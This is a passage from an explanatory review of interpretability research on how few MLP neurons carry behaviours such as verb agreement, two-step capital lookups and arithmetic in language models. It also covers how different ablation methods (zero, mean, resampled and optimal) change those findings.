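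The count of 200 covers only MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues describe the ablation as leaving all other computation in place. For a neuron circuit, that would include every attention head, including any that carries the subject's number to the position where the model chooses the verb. The 200 neurons are therefore enough to supply what the MLP layers add to agreement when attention is intact.

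Arora and colleagues examined the neurons in a larger circuit of 500 units for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. Neuron 4,140 in layer 17, for example, is strongly positive on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, the important neurons are mostly in the last layers and relate to the form of the verb.

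Others are harder to summarise. Neuron 11,158 in layer 30, which has the highest score, is strongly positive on the English pronoun "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. It counts as one unit, although its two signs seem to have different meanings.

### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement needs one piece of information about the subject. Arora and colleagues also studied a task with an intermediate step, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already used learned features to trace how one of the company's models answered this question, and had found separate groups of features for the two steps.

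Arora and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used RelP, with h′ set to zero, to score each neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits, and kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5 percent. They removed 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset at many positions. Such neurons are always active, so a comparison with zero gives them high scores even if they carry no information specific to the question.

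For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. Each neuron already had automatic descriptions, which a language model had written after seeing text that activates it strongly. From the 257, the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
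| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The groups match those that the Anthropic researchers found in a different model with a different kind of unit. This is limited evidence, since people who know which categories to expect can probably find some of them among 257 descriptions. A better test is to steer the groups by multiplying their activations and seeing how the answer changes. Arora and colleagues tried multipliers from −4 to 4. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state.

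They then steered a single neuron, neuron 8,079 in layer 23, across all 50 questions. It is the highest-scoring member of the "say a capital" group, and its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Using only multipliers between 0 and 2, they could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most questions. So this neuron strongly and consistently influences whether the model names a state or a capital. This doesn't show that the neuron stores any capitals, or that the other neurons in its group are dispensable.

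The steering tests also differ from a keep-only test. They show that the groups can change the answer, but not that the 257 neurons, let alone the 23, are enough to produce it.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, removed the hand-picking. The researchers calculated which words in the prompt drive each neuron and which answers the neuron makes more or less likely. An algorithm then sorted the neurons for all 50 questions into 64 groups, a number the researchers chose, and language models wrote the labels.

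On the Dallas question, the model normally gives Austin a probability of 96.5 percent. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made Texas the top answer, at 93.4 percent. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered Austin to 52.7 percent and raised Oklahoma to 22.1 percent. Most of the other groups had little effect when ablated alone. These results make it less likely that the researchers chose the original groups to fit what they hoped to find, although the work described here includes no confirmation by another team.

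### What each unit costs

Neurons have a practical advantage because they are already part of the model, while SAEs require extra training. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that current SAE circuit methods need an autoencoder at every layer and component. Arora and colleagues add that SAEs can split one concept over several features, and that following a model through training takes a lot of compute if each checkpoint needs new SAEs.

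The error term is a more basic problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, the error of one SAE at one position is a vector of 4,096 numbers with no interpretation. Including it in a circuit may put a lot of unexplained computation into one supposedly simple node, but without it the features may no longer do the task. A neuron circuit has no error term, because the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the layer's output.

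A small set of neurons can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that neurons tend to be less interpretable than SAE features, and that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they started with the top 1,000 neurons for agreement and removed connections instead of neurons, they also had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80 percent faithfulness.

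Automatic descriptions are of limited help in working out what a neuron does. In an addition experiment, Arora and colleagues found that neuron 10,436 in layer 28 contributes almost only when the sum ends in 7. Its description is about years, such as 2017 and 1797, in texts on US presidents and historical timelines. The final 7 is a clue in hindsight, but few readers would guess from the description that the neuron helps with addition.

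Such descriptions rely on the text around the point where a neuron is active. In the follow-up, Arora and colleagues found that eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron well only in the first three layers. Their descriptions use the whole prompt and the neuron's effect on the output. For the hand-made groups in the Dallas circuit, a language model's descriptions predicted the effects on the output better than a human expert's (average correlation of 0.81 versus 0.65).

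Feature circuits can also be hard to read. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues chose circuits small enough to annotate by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Each had a faithfulness of only 0.21. A neuron or feature circuit that people can read in full may therefore explain only a small part of the behaviour.

The agreement benchmark is also an easy case for sparsity. Each of its sentences follows one of four templates, and the experiment without changed prompts used the same sentences. The sentences in a pair differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, and the metric compares two forms of one verb. Mean ablation can preserve almost everything else, so the 200 neurons have to supply little more than that one bit. Arithmetic in Llama-3-8B requires choosing among hundreds of possible answers, and it took 3,200 neurons at the final position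 alone.

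## How much of a model's ordinary behaviour rests on few neurons?

Researchers chose the tasks for the arithmetic and agreement tests in advance, and those tasks may suit small circuits. But language models mostly continue ordinary text, where one prediction may depend on a grammar rule, the next on a fact and another on the layout of a web page. To find out how often a few neurons are enough for ordinary text, researchers have to search without choosing a behaviour first. In November 2026 Igor Shilov and four colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability research company, published such a search in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, the study that found eight addition neurons in layers 18 and 19 of Llama-3.1-8B.

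### Finding groups without naming a task

Shilov and colleagues ran the model on ten million prompts, half from educational web pages, a quarter from English Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages. They added about half a million prompts of kinds where they already expected sparse behaviour, such as code and quiz questions, so their expectations partly guided the search.

On each prompt, they scored every neuron at the final position by

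score = |hₙ × ∂ ln P(ŷ)/∂hₙ|,

where ŷ is the token that the model considers most likely. This is attribution patching with the comparison activation set to zero and the sign dropped, so a neuron that works against the prediction can score as highly as one that supports it. They recorded the top five neurons in each of layers 0 to 29, which gave a list of 150 neurons per prompt. They left out the last two layers because the scores there were less concentrated.

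Neurons on the same list may be working together, but two neurons that are each on many lists will often appear together by chance. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a pair's count exceeds the count expected by chance. Suppose one neuron is on 1 percent of ten million lists and another is on 2 percent. If they were independent, they would appear together on about 2,000 lists, with a standard deviation of about 45, so a count of 2,400 would give a z-score of about 9. The researchers linked two neurons in a graph if their z-score was at least 8 and they appeared together on at least five lists.

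A community-detection algorithm then divided the graph into groups of neurons with many strong links between them. It puts each neuron in only one group, and its resolution setting controls how finely it divides the graph. Shilov and colleagues ran it at six resolutions, pooled the results and kept groups of up to 128 neurons, which they call communities. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most important on more than 20 percent of prompts.

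### Three causal tests

So far the communities are only correlations between attribution scores. To test them causally, Shilov and colleagues took another ten million prompts from the same sources and measured how far each ablation moved the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence. A community passes on a prompt only if it meets three conditions within the same set of layers:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the tested layers | KL divergence required |
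|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

If the intact model were certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 would mean that ablation had cut the token's probability to about 50 percent, and a divergence of 0.2 would mean a cut to about 82 percent. The layer test is needed because when a layer contributes nothing to a prediction, removing the whole layer does no harm, so any community in it would look sufficient.

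Zero ablation is usually harsher than the mean ablation used in most of the earlier experiments, though sparing the always-on neurons probably offsets some of that. In other respects the test is lenient. It changes activations only at the final position, and it does not ablate attention heads or MLP layers outside the tested set. A community also needs to pass on only one of several sets of layers. If it has members in layers 2, 5 and 8, those sets are each layer alone, 2 and 5, 5 and 8, and all three.

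### Six neurons for "an"

One of the communities deals with the article "an", after which the next word must begin with a vowel sound. The whole community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7 percent of them ended in "an". This shows that the community is specific to the article, but not how often the model depends on these neurons after "an". Shilov and colleagues therefore drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them, and tested six of its neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Those layers contain 86,016 neurons, four of them always on.

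| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |
| Only the six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |

The intact model gave its top token an average probability of 0.57, so a mean change of 0.42 is large. Setting six random neurons to zero had almost no effect on most prompts.

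Without the six neurons, the model can predict a word that fits the meaning but not the article "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", it normally predicts "essential" with a probability of 75 percent, but with the six neurons set to zero, its top prediction is "crucial". For some prompts, the prediction hardly changes. After "to give you an", the model still predicts "example", presumably because it has learned the whole expression.

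Removing the six neurons caused a higher median divergence than removing almost every neuron in their layers. Perhaps some of the other neurons make words that begin with a consonant more likely, and the six normally outweigh that effect. The six also overlap in function, since removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

As in the agreement experiments, the neurons supply only one simple distinction. Picking "essential" from all the adjectives that could describe the role of diagnostic services depends instead on the attention heads and the other 26 MLP layers, which the test leaves intact.

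### What the communities do

The search found thousands of communities. Here are a few of them, each with one prompt and the model's top prediction before and after the community's removal:

| Function | Neurons | Layers with members | Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there | are | is |
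| Detect a plural -s | 9 | 7 | Finally, some NGOs | are | leaders |
| Copy a name from earlier in the text | 7 | 4 | … Delta.exe should check the | Delta | location |
| Multiply and divide | 42 | 4 | Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x | 47 | 43 |
| Complete "each other" | 6 | 5 | farmers often come together to help | each | their |
| Suppress "fraction" | 2 | 1 | we could conceivably give | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |

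The multiplication community also matters for unit conversions, such as kilometres to miles. The last community in the table is an example of calibration, in which neurons lower the probability of a word that the model would otherwise predict too readily.

To see what kinds of behaviour the search finds most often, Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 communities, namely those from one resolution that had passed on at least ten held-out prompts:

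| Kind of behaviour | Share of the prompts that the communities cover | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Completing common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing single tokens | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing a word from its first part | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

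Grammar needs few communities because each one applies to many sentences, while a community for a single phrase applies only when that phrase appears. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, copying from the text and recalling facts, accounts for 2.9 percent of the covered prompts. Communities from this resolution cover less than 6 percent of all prompts, so this category accounts for at most about one prompt in 600. Most of the behaviour the method finds in ordinary text is therefore simpler than the arithmetic in the earlier experiments. The labels are approximate, and Shilov and colleagues warn that some may be wrong or too broad.

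The kinds of neuron also differ in depth. Neurons that suppress or promote single tokens are mostly in the deepest layers searched. Word-completion neurons are most common in layer 0, where the model first processes the fragment, with a second peak around layers 15 to 17. Grammar neurons are more concentrated from layer 18 onward, although the "an" group is an exception. Retrieval and computation neurons peak around layers 17 to 22, which fits where other researchers had located arithmetic in models of this size.

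### One prompt in ten

On 10.3 percent of the held-out prompts, at least one community passed all three tests on at least one layer. The figure was 8.7 percent for four or more layers at once and 3.3 percent for twelve or more. With communities limited to 16 neurons, the figure for at least one layer was still 6.7 percent.

Shilov and colleagues call such a prompt "explained", meaning only that the community accounts for what certain MLP layers contribute at the final position. When a prompt counts as explained because of a single layer, the model still has 31 intact MLP layers and all its attention heads, so 10.3 percent is not the share of predictions that depend on only 128 neurons in total.

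With thousands of communities and many sets of layers to try, some successes will occur by chance. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues repeated the search with one million prompts and then shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. The shuffling preserved each community's size and layers, and the number of communities each neuron belonged to. The real communities covered 9.94 percent of the prompts, compared with 2.91 percent for the shuffled ones.

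Shuffling is a stricter control than drawing neurons at random, because every shuffled group consists of neurons the search had already picked as important. Roughly three-tenths of the coverage doesn't depend on which of these neurons are grouped together. Some of the shuffled groups that pass may still be examples of sparsity, since a group can pass by including one neuron that accounts for most of the behaviour.

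In the smaller search, Shilov and colleagues also compared ways of ranking neurons. When they ranked by gradient alone, coverage fell to 6.31 percent. Ranking by activation size alone gave 2.5 to 2.8 percent, slightly worse than shuffling, so a strong activation is a poor guide to which neurons carry a prediction.

### The uncovered prompts

About 90 percent of the prompts remain unexplained, but the model does not necessarily handle them with a distributed code. A prompt can fail the layer test even if the model uses few neurons for it, because later layers can make up for the loss of the tested ones and keep the divergence below 0.7.

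The size limit excludes some circuits that count as sparse by other standards. Nikankin and colleagues needed 3,200 neurons, 25 times the maximum for a community, for each arithmetic operator in a model of the same size. The search also works only at the final position, so it cannot find a group that begins to act at an earlier word. In Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits, for instance, important neurons responded at the subject noun, several words before the verb.

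Other failures could come from the search. The gradient may underestimate a neuron's effect, or a behaviour may be too rare for its neurons to coincide often enough. The algorithm could also separate neurons that work together, because it assigns each neuron to only one group at each resolution, even if the neuron takes part in several mechanisms. Shilov and colleagues therefore say that their coverage is not an upper limit on how much behaviour is sparse.

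They speculate that a model may dedicate neurons to computations that are frequent and exact, such as closing a parenthesis, because keeping these computations separate reduces interference from everything else. That could explain why the communities do mostly simple things. But a search that relies on repeated coincidence will find frequent behaviours more easily, as they acknowledge, so the pattern might reflect the method more than the model.

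### Keeping a different set for every token

A community has to recur, with the same neurons carrying the same kind of prediction on many prompts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, drops that condition and lets the kept neurons change from one token to the next. The model is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

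On every token, Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the experts the router chose, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. Loss is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. If the loss started at 2, this rise would bring it to 2.058 and lower the typical probability of the right token from 13.5 to 12.8 percent.

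The result covers ordinary text as a whole, unlike the communities, but it supports a weaker claim about where behaviour is located. If every token needs 8 percent of the neurons and different tokens need different ones, a page of text may well use all of them, in which case no fixed set of neurons carries any particular behaviour.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, objected that the sparsity figures came from a single model. It also noted that the test left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 8. If the shared expert's neurons are also ranked, keeping 12 percent gives the same rise in loss.

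The inneratom-ai study then measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, allowing each the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. Seventeen of them were dense models, which have one MLP per layer and no router. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
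|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Whether larger models are sparser therefore depends on whether "few" means a proportion or a count. The count seems more relevant to someone hoping to interpret a circuit neuron by neuron.

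These counts are far above the 200 neurons for agreement or the 3,200 for arithmetic, and several differences between the tests would tend to raise them. The loss depends on the probability of the right token among all possible tokens, while the agreement metric compares only two verb forms. Setting neurons to zero also removes their average contribution, and pruning the whole model lets errors accumulate through every layer. Both studies kept the neurons with the strongest activations, but Shilov and colleagues had found activation strength to be a poor guide to causal importance in Llama-3.1-8B. With a better ranking, fewer neurons might be enough, so the counts are best read as upper limits on what each model needs.

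### Are neurons "already clean"?

Goodfire also argues that people can understand neurons one at a time. Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes this argument most broadly, as a working hypothesis. Cammarata helped develop the original evidence for superposition in image models, including a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be hidden among unrelated dog neurons. He now believes he and his co-author misinterpreted the circuit, because no later neuron reads the supposed hidden combination.

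A well-known polysemantic neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises Cammarata's new account, in which the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

The essay also reports that when Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Earlier researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in that layer. He then varied the network's size over a 300-fold range. Neurons in the small versions represented broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a large network had several for different kinds of car. If a lack of neurons forced a network to store unrelated features together, the small versions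 should have had many mixed neurons instead.

Cammarata attributes most remaining polysemanticity in language models to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so one neuron can have a different job at each pole. He cautions that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single job.

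Tigges and colleagues provide more systematic evidence for part of this. They found that most neurons in their model had a single causal role or one that clearly dominated. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. It could also predict strong activations well enough to undo 73 percent of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. Some neurons remained polysemantic.

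Every neuron in a model could have a clear role, and the model could still combine thousands of them to produce one answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found something like this for facts. They studied both what activates neurons and what they add to the output, and estimated that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. Yet they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

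Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives a theoretical reason why features might overlap less in the neurons than in the rest of the model. Linsefors expects features to share directions in the residual stream, where the pressure to compress is much greater. In Llama-3-8B, for example, 458,752 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors argues that the same sharing in the MLP neurons would cause too much interference. This is a prediction about well-trained models in general, and it would allow a quantity to be concentrated in a few neurons but overlap with many other quantities once those neurons have written it to the stream.

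Other researchers were less convinced by the essay. According to the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings. Cammarata himself says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and this is where local and distributed codes differ.

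Two replies raise problems with the data used to test the neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the field was meant partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, so a tidy result on familiar text may not apply to the cases that matter most. The inneratom-ai study found that in two mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons looked very selective on the tokens its router sent them, but almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The study did not repeat this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on the identity of the token.

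### Neurons that matter for one kind of task

Communities are small and mostly do simple things. In August 2026, Han, Andreas and colleagues looked for specialisation at a much larger scale in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They asked whether models divide their neurons among broad abilities, much as the human brain has separate networks for language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and reasoning about the physical world.

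Han and colleagues collected 46 tasks from these four domains and ran them on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Every problem came in two versions with different right answers. One pair was 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and another was a story about someone taking credit for another person's work and a story about someone helping with a flat tyre. The researchers used attribution patching on these pairs to find the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task. The lists for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9 percent on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap, without knowing the domains, nearly recovered all four domains.

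The causal experiment was a knockout test with resampling. Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task, gave the model a different task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the other version of the problem. The table gives the average loss of accuracy:

| Domain of the selected neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
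| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All four | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The replacement value can add evidence for the wrong answer as well as delete information, but mean and zero ablation gave similar results. Shared vocabulary doesn't seem to explain the pattern either. GPT-2, which is too weak to solve the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

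These results show selective necessity, meaning that the neurons matter much more for their own domain than for others. The experiment cannot show that the selected 0.1 percent of neurons are sufficient, because all the others kept working. It also doesn't establish necessity in the strong sense, which would require comparing the damage from ablating the selected neurons with the score when every neuron is ablated.

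The use of paired problems makes it especially doubtful that the listed neurons are sufficient. Suppose a model needs 10 percent of its neurons to read a story and another 0.1 percent to work out how a character feels. If the reading neurons respond similarly to both versions of the story, attribution patching gives them low scores and the list contains mainly the second group. Removing that group would impair social reasoning and little else, as Han and colleagues found, but a model that kept only that group could not read the story.

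## How far does the result depend on what replaces the ablated neurons?

When Nikankin and colleagues keep 200 neurons in a layer of 14,336, they choose the values of the other 14,136. Later layers then receive a sum that consists mostly of these replacement values. The replacements can make the answer wrong even if the kept neurons do everything the task needs. They can also supply something the kept neurons lack.

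### Four replacement values

We can split a neuron's activation on a prompt into its mean over a reference set and its deviation from that mean:

hₙ = μₙ + δₙ.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that, for attention heads, zero ablation removes both the mean and the deviation from it, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling replaces the deviation with one from another prompt. Optimal ablation uses a constant trained to do as little damage as possible.

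| Ablation | Replacement for hₙ | What remains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing | Removes signals that every prompt needs |
| Mean | μₙ | What the reference prompts share | The mean may be a value the neuron never takes |
| Resampling | μₙ + δ′ₙ, from another prompt | What the prompts share, plus the other prompt's content | Pushes the model towards another answer |
| Optimal | A constant trained on the task | Whatever fixed value helps most | The constant may help with the task |

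Zero and mean ablation are nearly the same intervention when a neuron's mean activation μₙ is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to ablate the 1 percent of units most involved in grammar in seven model families. In five families, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher, and the mean activations were tiny. In GPT-2, where the means are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. But the study used a single mean across all units, which could be near zero even if many units have large individual means.

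The choice between zero and mean ablation also made little difference for five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating them lowered arithmetic performance by 60 percent when they were replaced with zeros and by 55 percent when they were replaced with means.

### Missing information and false information

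Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or may conflict with what the intact components supply and so give later layers combinations of activations that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model needed the neuron's information.

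Resampling is especially prone to spoofing. Miller and colleagues retested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that helps to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When they set everything outside the circuit to its mean, the model was right 33 percent of the time, which is chance. When they used values from other prompts instead, it was never right, because those values favoured a particular wrong sport. Neither score refutes the original researchers, who were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit.

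The same effect can decide whether a small set of neurons passes a test. Suppose the score is the logit of 158, the right answer, minus the logit of 38, the answer to another prompt. The intact model scores 10 on the first prompt and −10 on the second, and the score is 0 when every neuron is set to its mean. In a linear model, if we keep neurons that carry 30 percent of the signal and set the rest to their means, the score is 3, so 158 has the higher logit. If the rest instead take their values from the second prompt, they contribute −7, so the score is −4 and 38 has the higher logit.

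Faithfulness is 0.3 in both cases, because resampling also lowers the baseline from 0 to −10, but resampling changes the answer from right to wrong. When the other neurons are resampled, the kept set must carry more than half of the signal for the answer to be right, whereas a tiny share can be enough when they are mean-ablated.

Resampling from unrelated text harms performance even more. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) ablated a random half of the coordinates inside Mistral 7B's attention layers. The intact model's top prediction was right for 60.1 percent of tokens. Accuracy fell to 49.7 percent when means replaced the ablated values and 48.0 percent when zeros did. With values taken from random characters, random tokens or generated text, it fell to between 17.9 and 27.0 percent.

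A unit's mean can also be a value the unit rarely takes. Pochinkov and colleagues show a unit whose activations cluster around two values, with the mean between them. They therefore tried replacing each unit's activation with its most common value, which did slightly better than the mean in Mistral, at 51.3 percent. They studied only attention, and MLP neurons have differently shaped activation distributions.

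### The constant that does the least damage

To minimise spoofing, Li and Janson search for the best constant. If M(x) is the model's output on prompt x, and M(x, a) is its output with the ablated component fixed at a, the optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's prompts,

where L measures how far apart two outputs are. In their circuit experiments, L is KL divergence. They start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

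No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant, a*. The loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Like a*, zeros, means and resampled values reveal nothing about the prompt, so if they do more damage than a*, the excess must come from spoofing.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on half of the prompts and 4 on the other half, and the next layer computes ReLU(h − 3), which gives 0 or 1. The mean activation is 2, for which the next layer gives 0. If L is the squared error, mean ablation, zero ablation and resampling all have an average loss of 0.5. The best constant is 3.5, which gives 0.5 on every prompt and a loss of 0.25, so half of the loss from the usual methods is avoidable. If the next layer were linear, the mean would be optimal for squared error.

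Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2 on "John and Mary" sentences. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation caused 11 percent as much loss as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. So even with mean ablation, most of the loss typically did not come from missing information.

They then searched for the circuits, or sets of connections between components, that performed best under each type of ablation. With 1,000 connections, the best circuit's loss under optimal ablation was 62 percent lower than under mean ablation and 88 percent lower than under resampling. The advantage was larger for smaller circuits. So a circuit needs fewer connections to reach a given loss when the rest of the model is set to optimal constants.

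The type of ablation also affects how good an existing circuit looks. Earlier researchers had built a circuit for this task by hand. Under the other types of ablation, the search found circuits that were no larger than the manual one and had about 85 percent less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent less loss than the manual one.

If MLP neurons behave similarly, tests with mean ablation may overstate how many neurons a task needs, because some of the kept neurons may be there to counteract the odd effects of the means. But the trained constants used in optimal ablation can also help with the task in general, for example by making all names likelier when the answer is always a name. A smaller circuit under optimal ablation may therefore explain less of the behaviour. Li and Janson tested connections between attention heads and MLP layers, and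 nobody seems to have used optimal constants to repeat the neuron counts for arithmetic or agreement.

### Which prompts should the means come from?

Naganna and colleagues computed their means from a large set of arithmetic problems that they did not use for testing. Because the code, symbol and short-story prompts differ in length, they aligned them at the final token and took a separate mean for each position. The ablated neurons at the final position therefore had values typical of the point just before an arithmetic answer.

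With such means, ablated neurons can go on signalling that a number comes next. Means from ordinary text would change that. If a neuron's activation is about 4 at the end of every arithmetic problem but averages 0.2 over ordinary text, the signal disappears unless we keep the neuron. The reference set therefore determines what the kept neurons have to supply:

| Means taken over | What the ablated neurons still supply | What the kept neurons must supply |
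|---|---|---|
| Subtraction problems | The format, the operation and the expectation of a number | What depends on the operands |
| Problems with all four operators | The format and the expectation of a number | What depends on the operands or the operator |
| Ordinary text | Only what is typical of text in general | Also the recognition that this is arithmetic |

A small faithful set found with means over arithmetic prompts thus shows which neurons make one answer differ from another, but not everything the MLP layers do to produce an answer. Miller and colleagues argue that, in such tests generally, the choice of ablation partly defines the task. With zero ablation, a circuit for the "John and Mary" sentences must work out that a name comes next, while means over sentences of the same kind already supply that information.

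Using means over ordinary text would test the broader claim that a few neurons are enough to do arithmetic from a neutral starting point. More neurons would probably be needed, though perhaps not many more, because the intact attention heads and early layers also carry information about the format. But ordinary text has no position that corresponds to the equals sign, so the means would mix many kinds of token, and they could conflict with intact components that still signal arithmetic. No published work seems to compare the two reference sets directly for arithmetic or agreement neurons.

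Replacing activations with their mean over a whole set of task prompts removes more information than patching between matched pairs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) makes this point about information that differs between pairs but not within them. For example, "The parents" and "The parent" share a noun, so patching from one to the other preserves the model's information about that noun. A mean over 300 pairs with different nouns removes it. The paper therefore describes circuits found with mean ablation as much more complete.

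It also acknowledges that mean ablation is far from the strictest test. If researchers claim that a neuron only signals whether its activation is above some threshold, then replacing that activation with any other natural value above the threshold should work equally well. Causal scrubbing tests claims in this way, and in early experiments even one part of it was much harder to pass than mean ablation.

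### Twelve neurons that hardly vary

A signal shared by all the prompts can make neurons look important even when they carry nothing specific to the question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found such a case in Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz scored the margin, the logit of the right letter minus that of the wrong one. Single-neuron tests and gradient estimates were used to choose 12 MLP neurons in layers 14 and 21 that had large effects when set to zero.

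| Replacement for the 12 neurons at the final position | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | −27% |
| Mean over other capital questions | 0% |
| Values from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from another question with the other correct letter | +1% |

Setting 12 random neurons to zero also changed nothing, so the selected group passed the usual control. The effects also carried over to rephrased questions, and zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24 percent on ten new questions. But mean ablation barely changed these neurons' activations, which had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their mean by only 0.12.

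Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the strongest effect on all ten questions, and it still did when Yavuz swapped the two options. If it always pushed towards one letter, it would reduce the margin whenever the other letter was right. The neuron therefore probably amplifies a preference that other components have formed, and does so for any question in this format.

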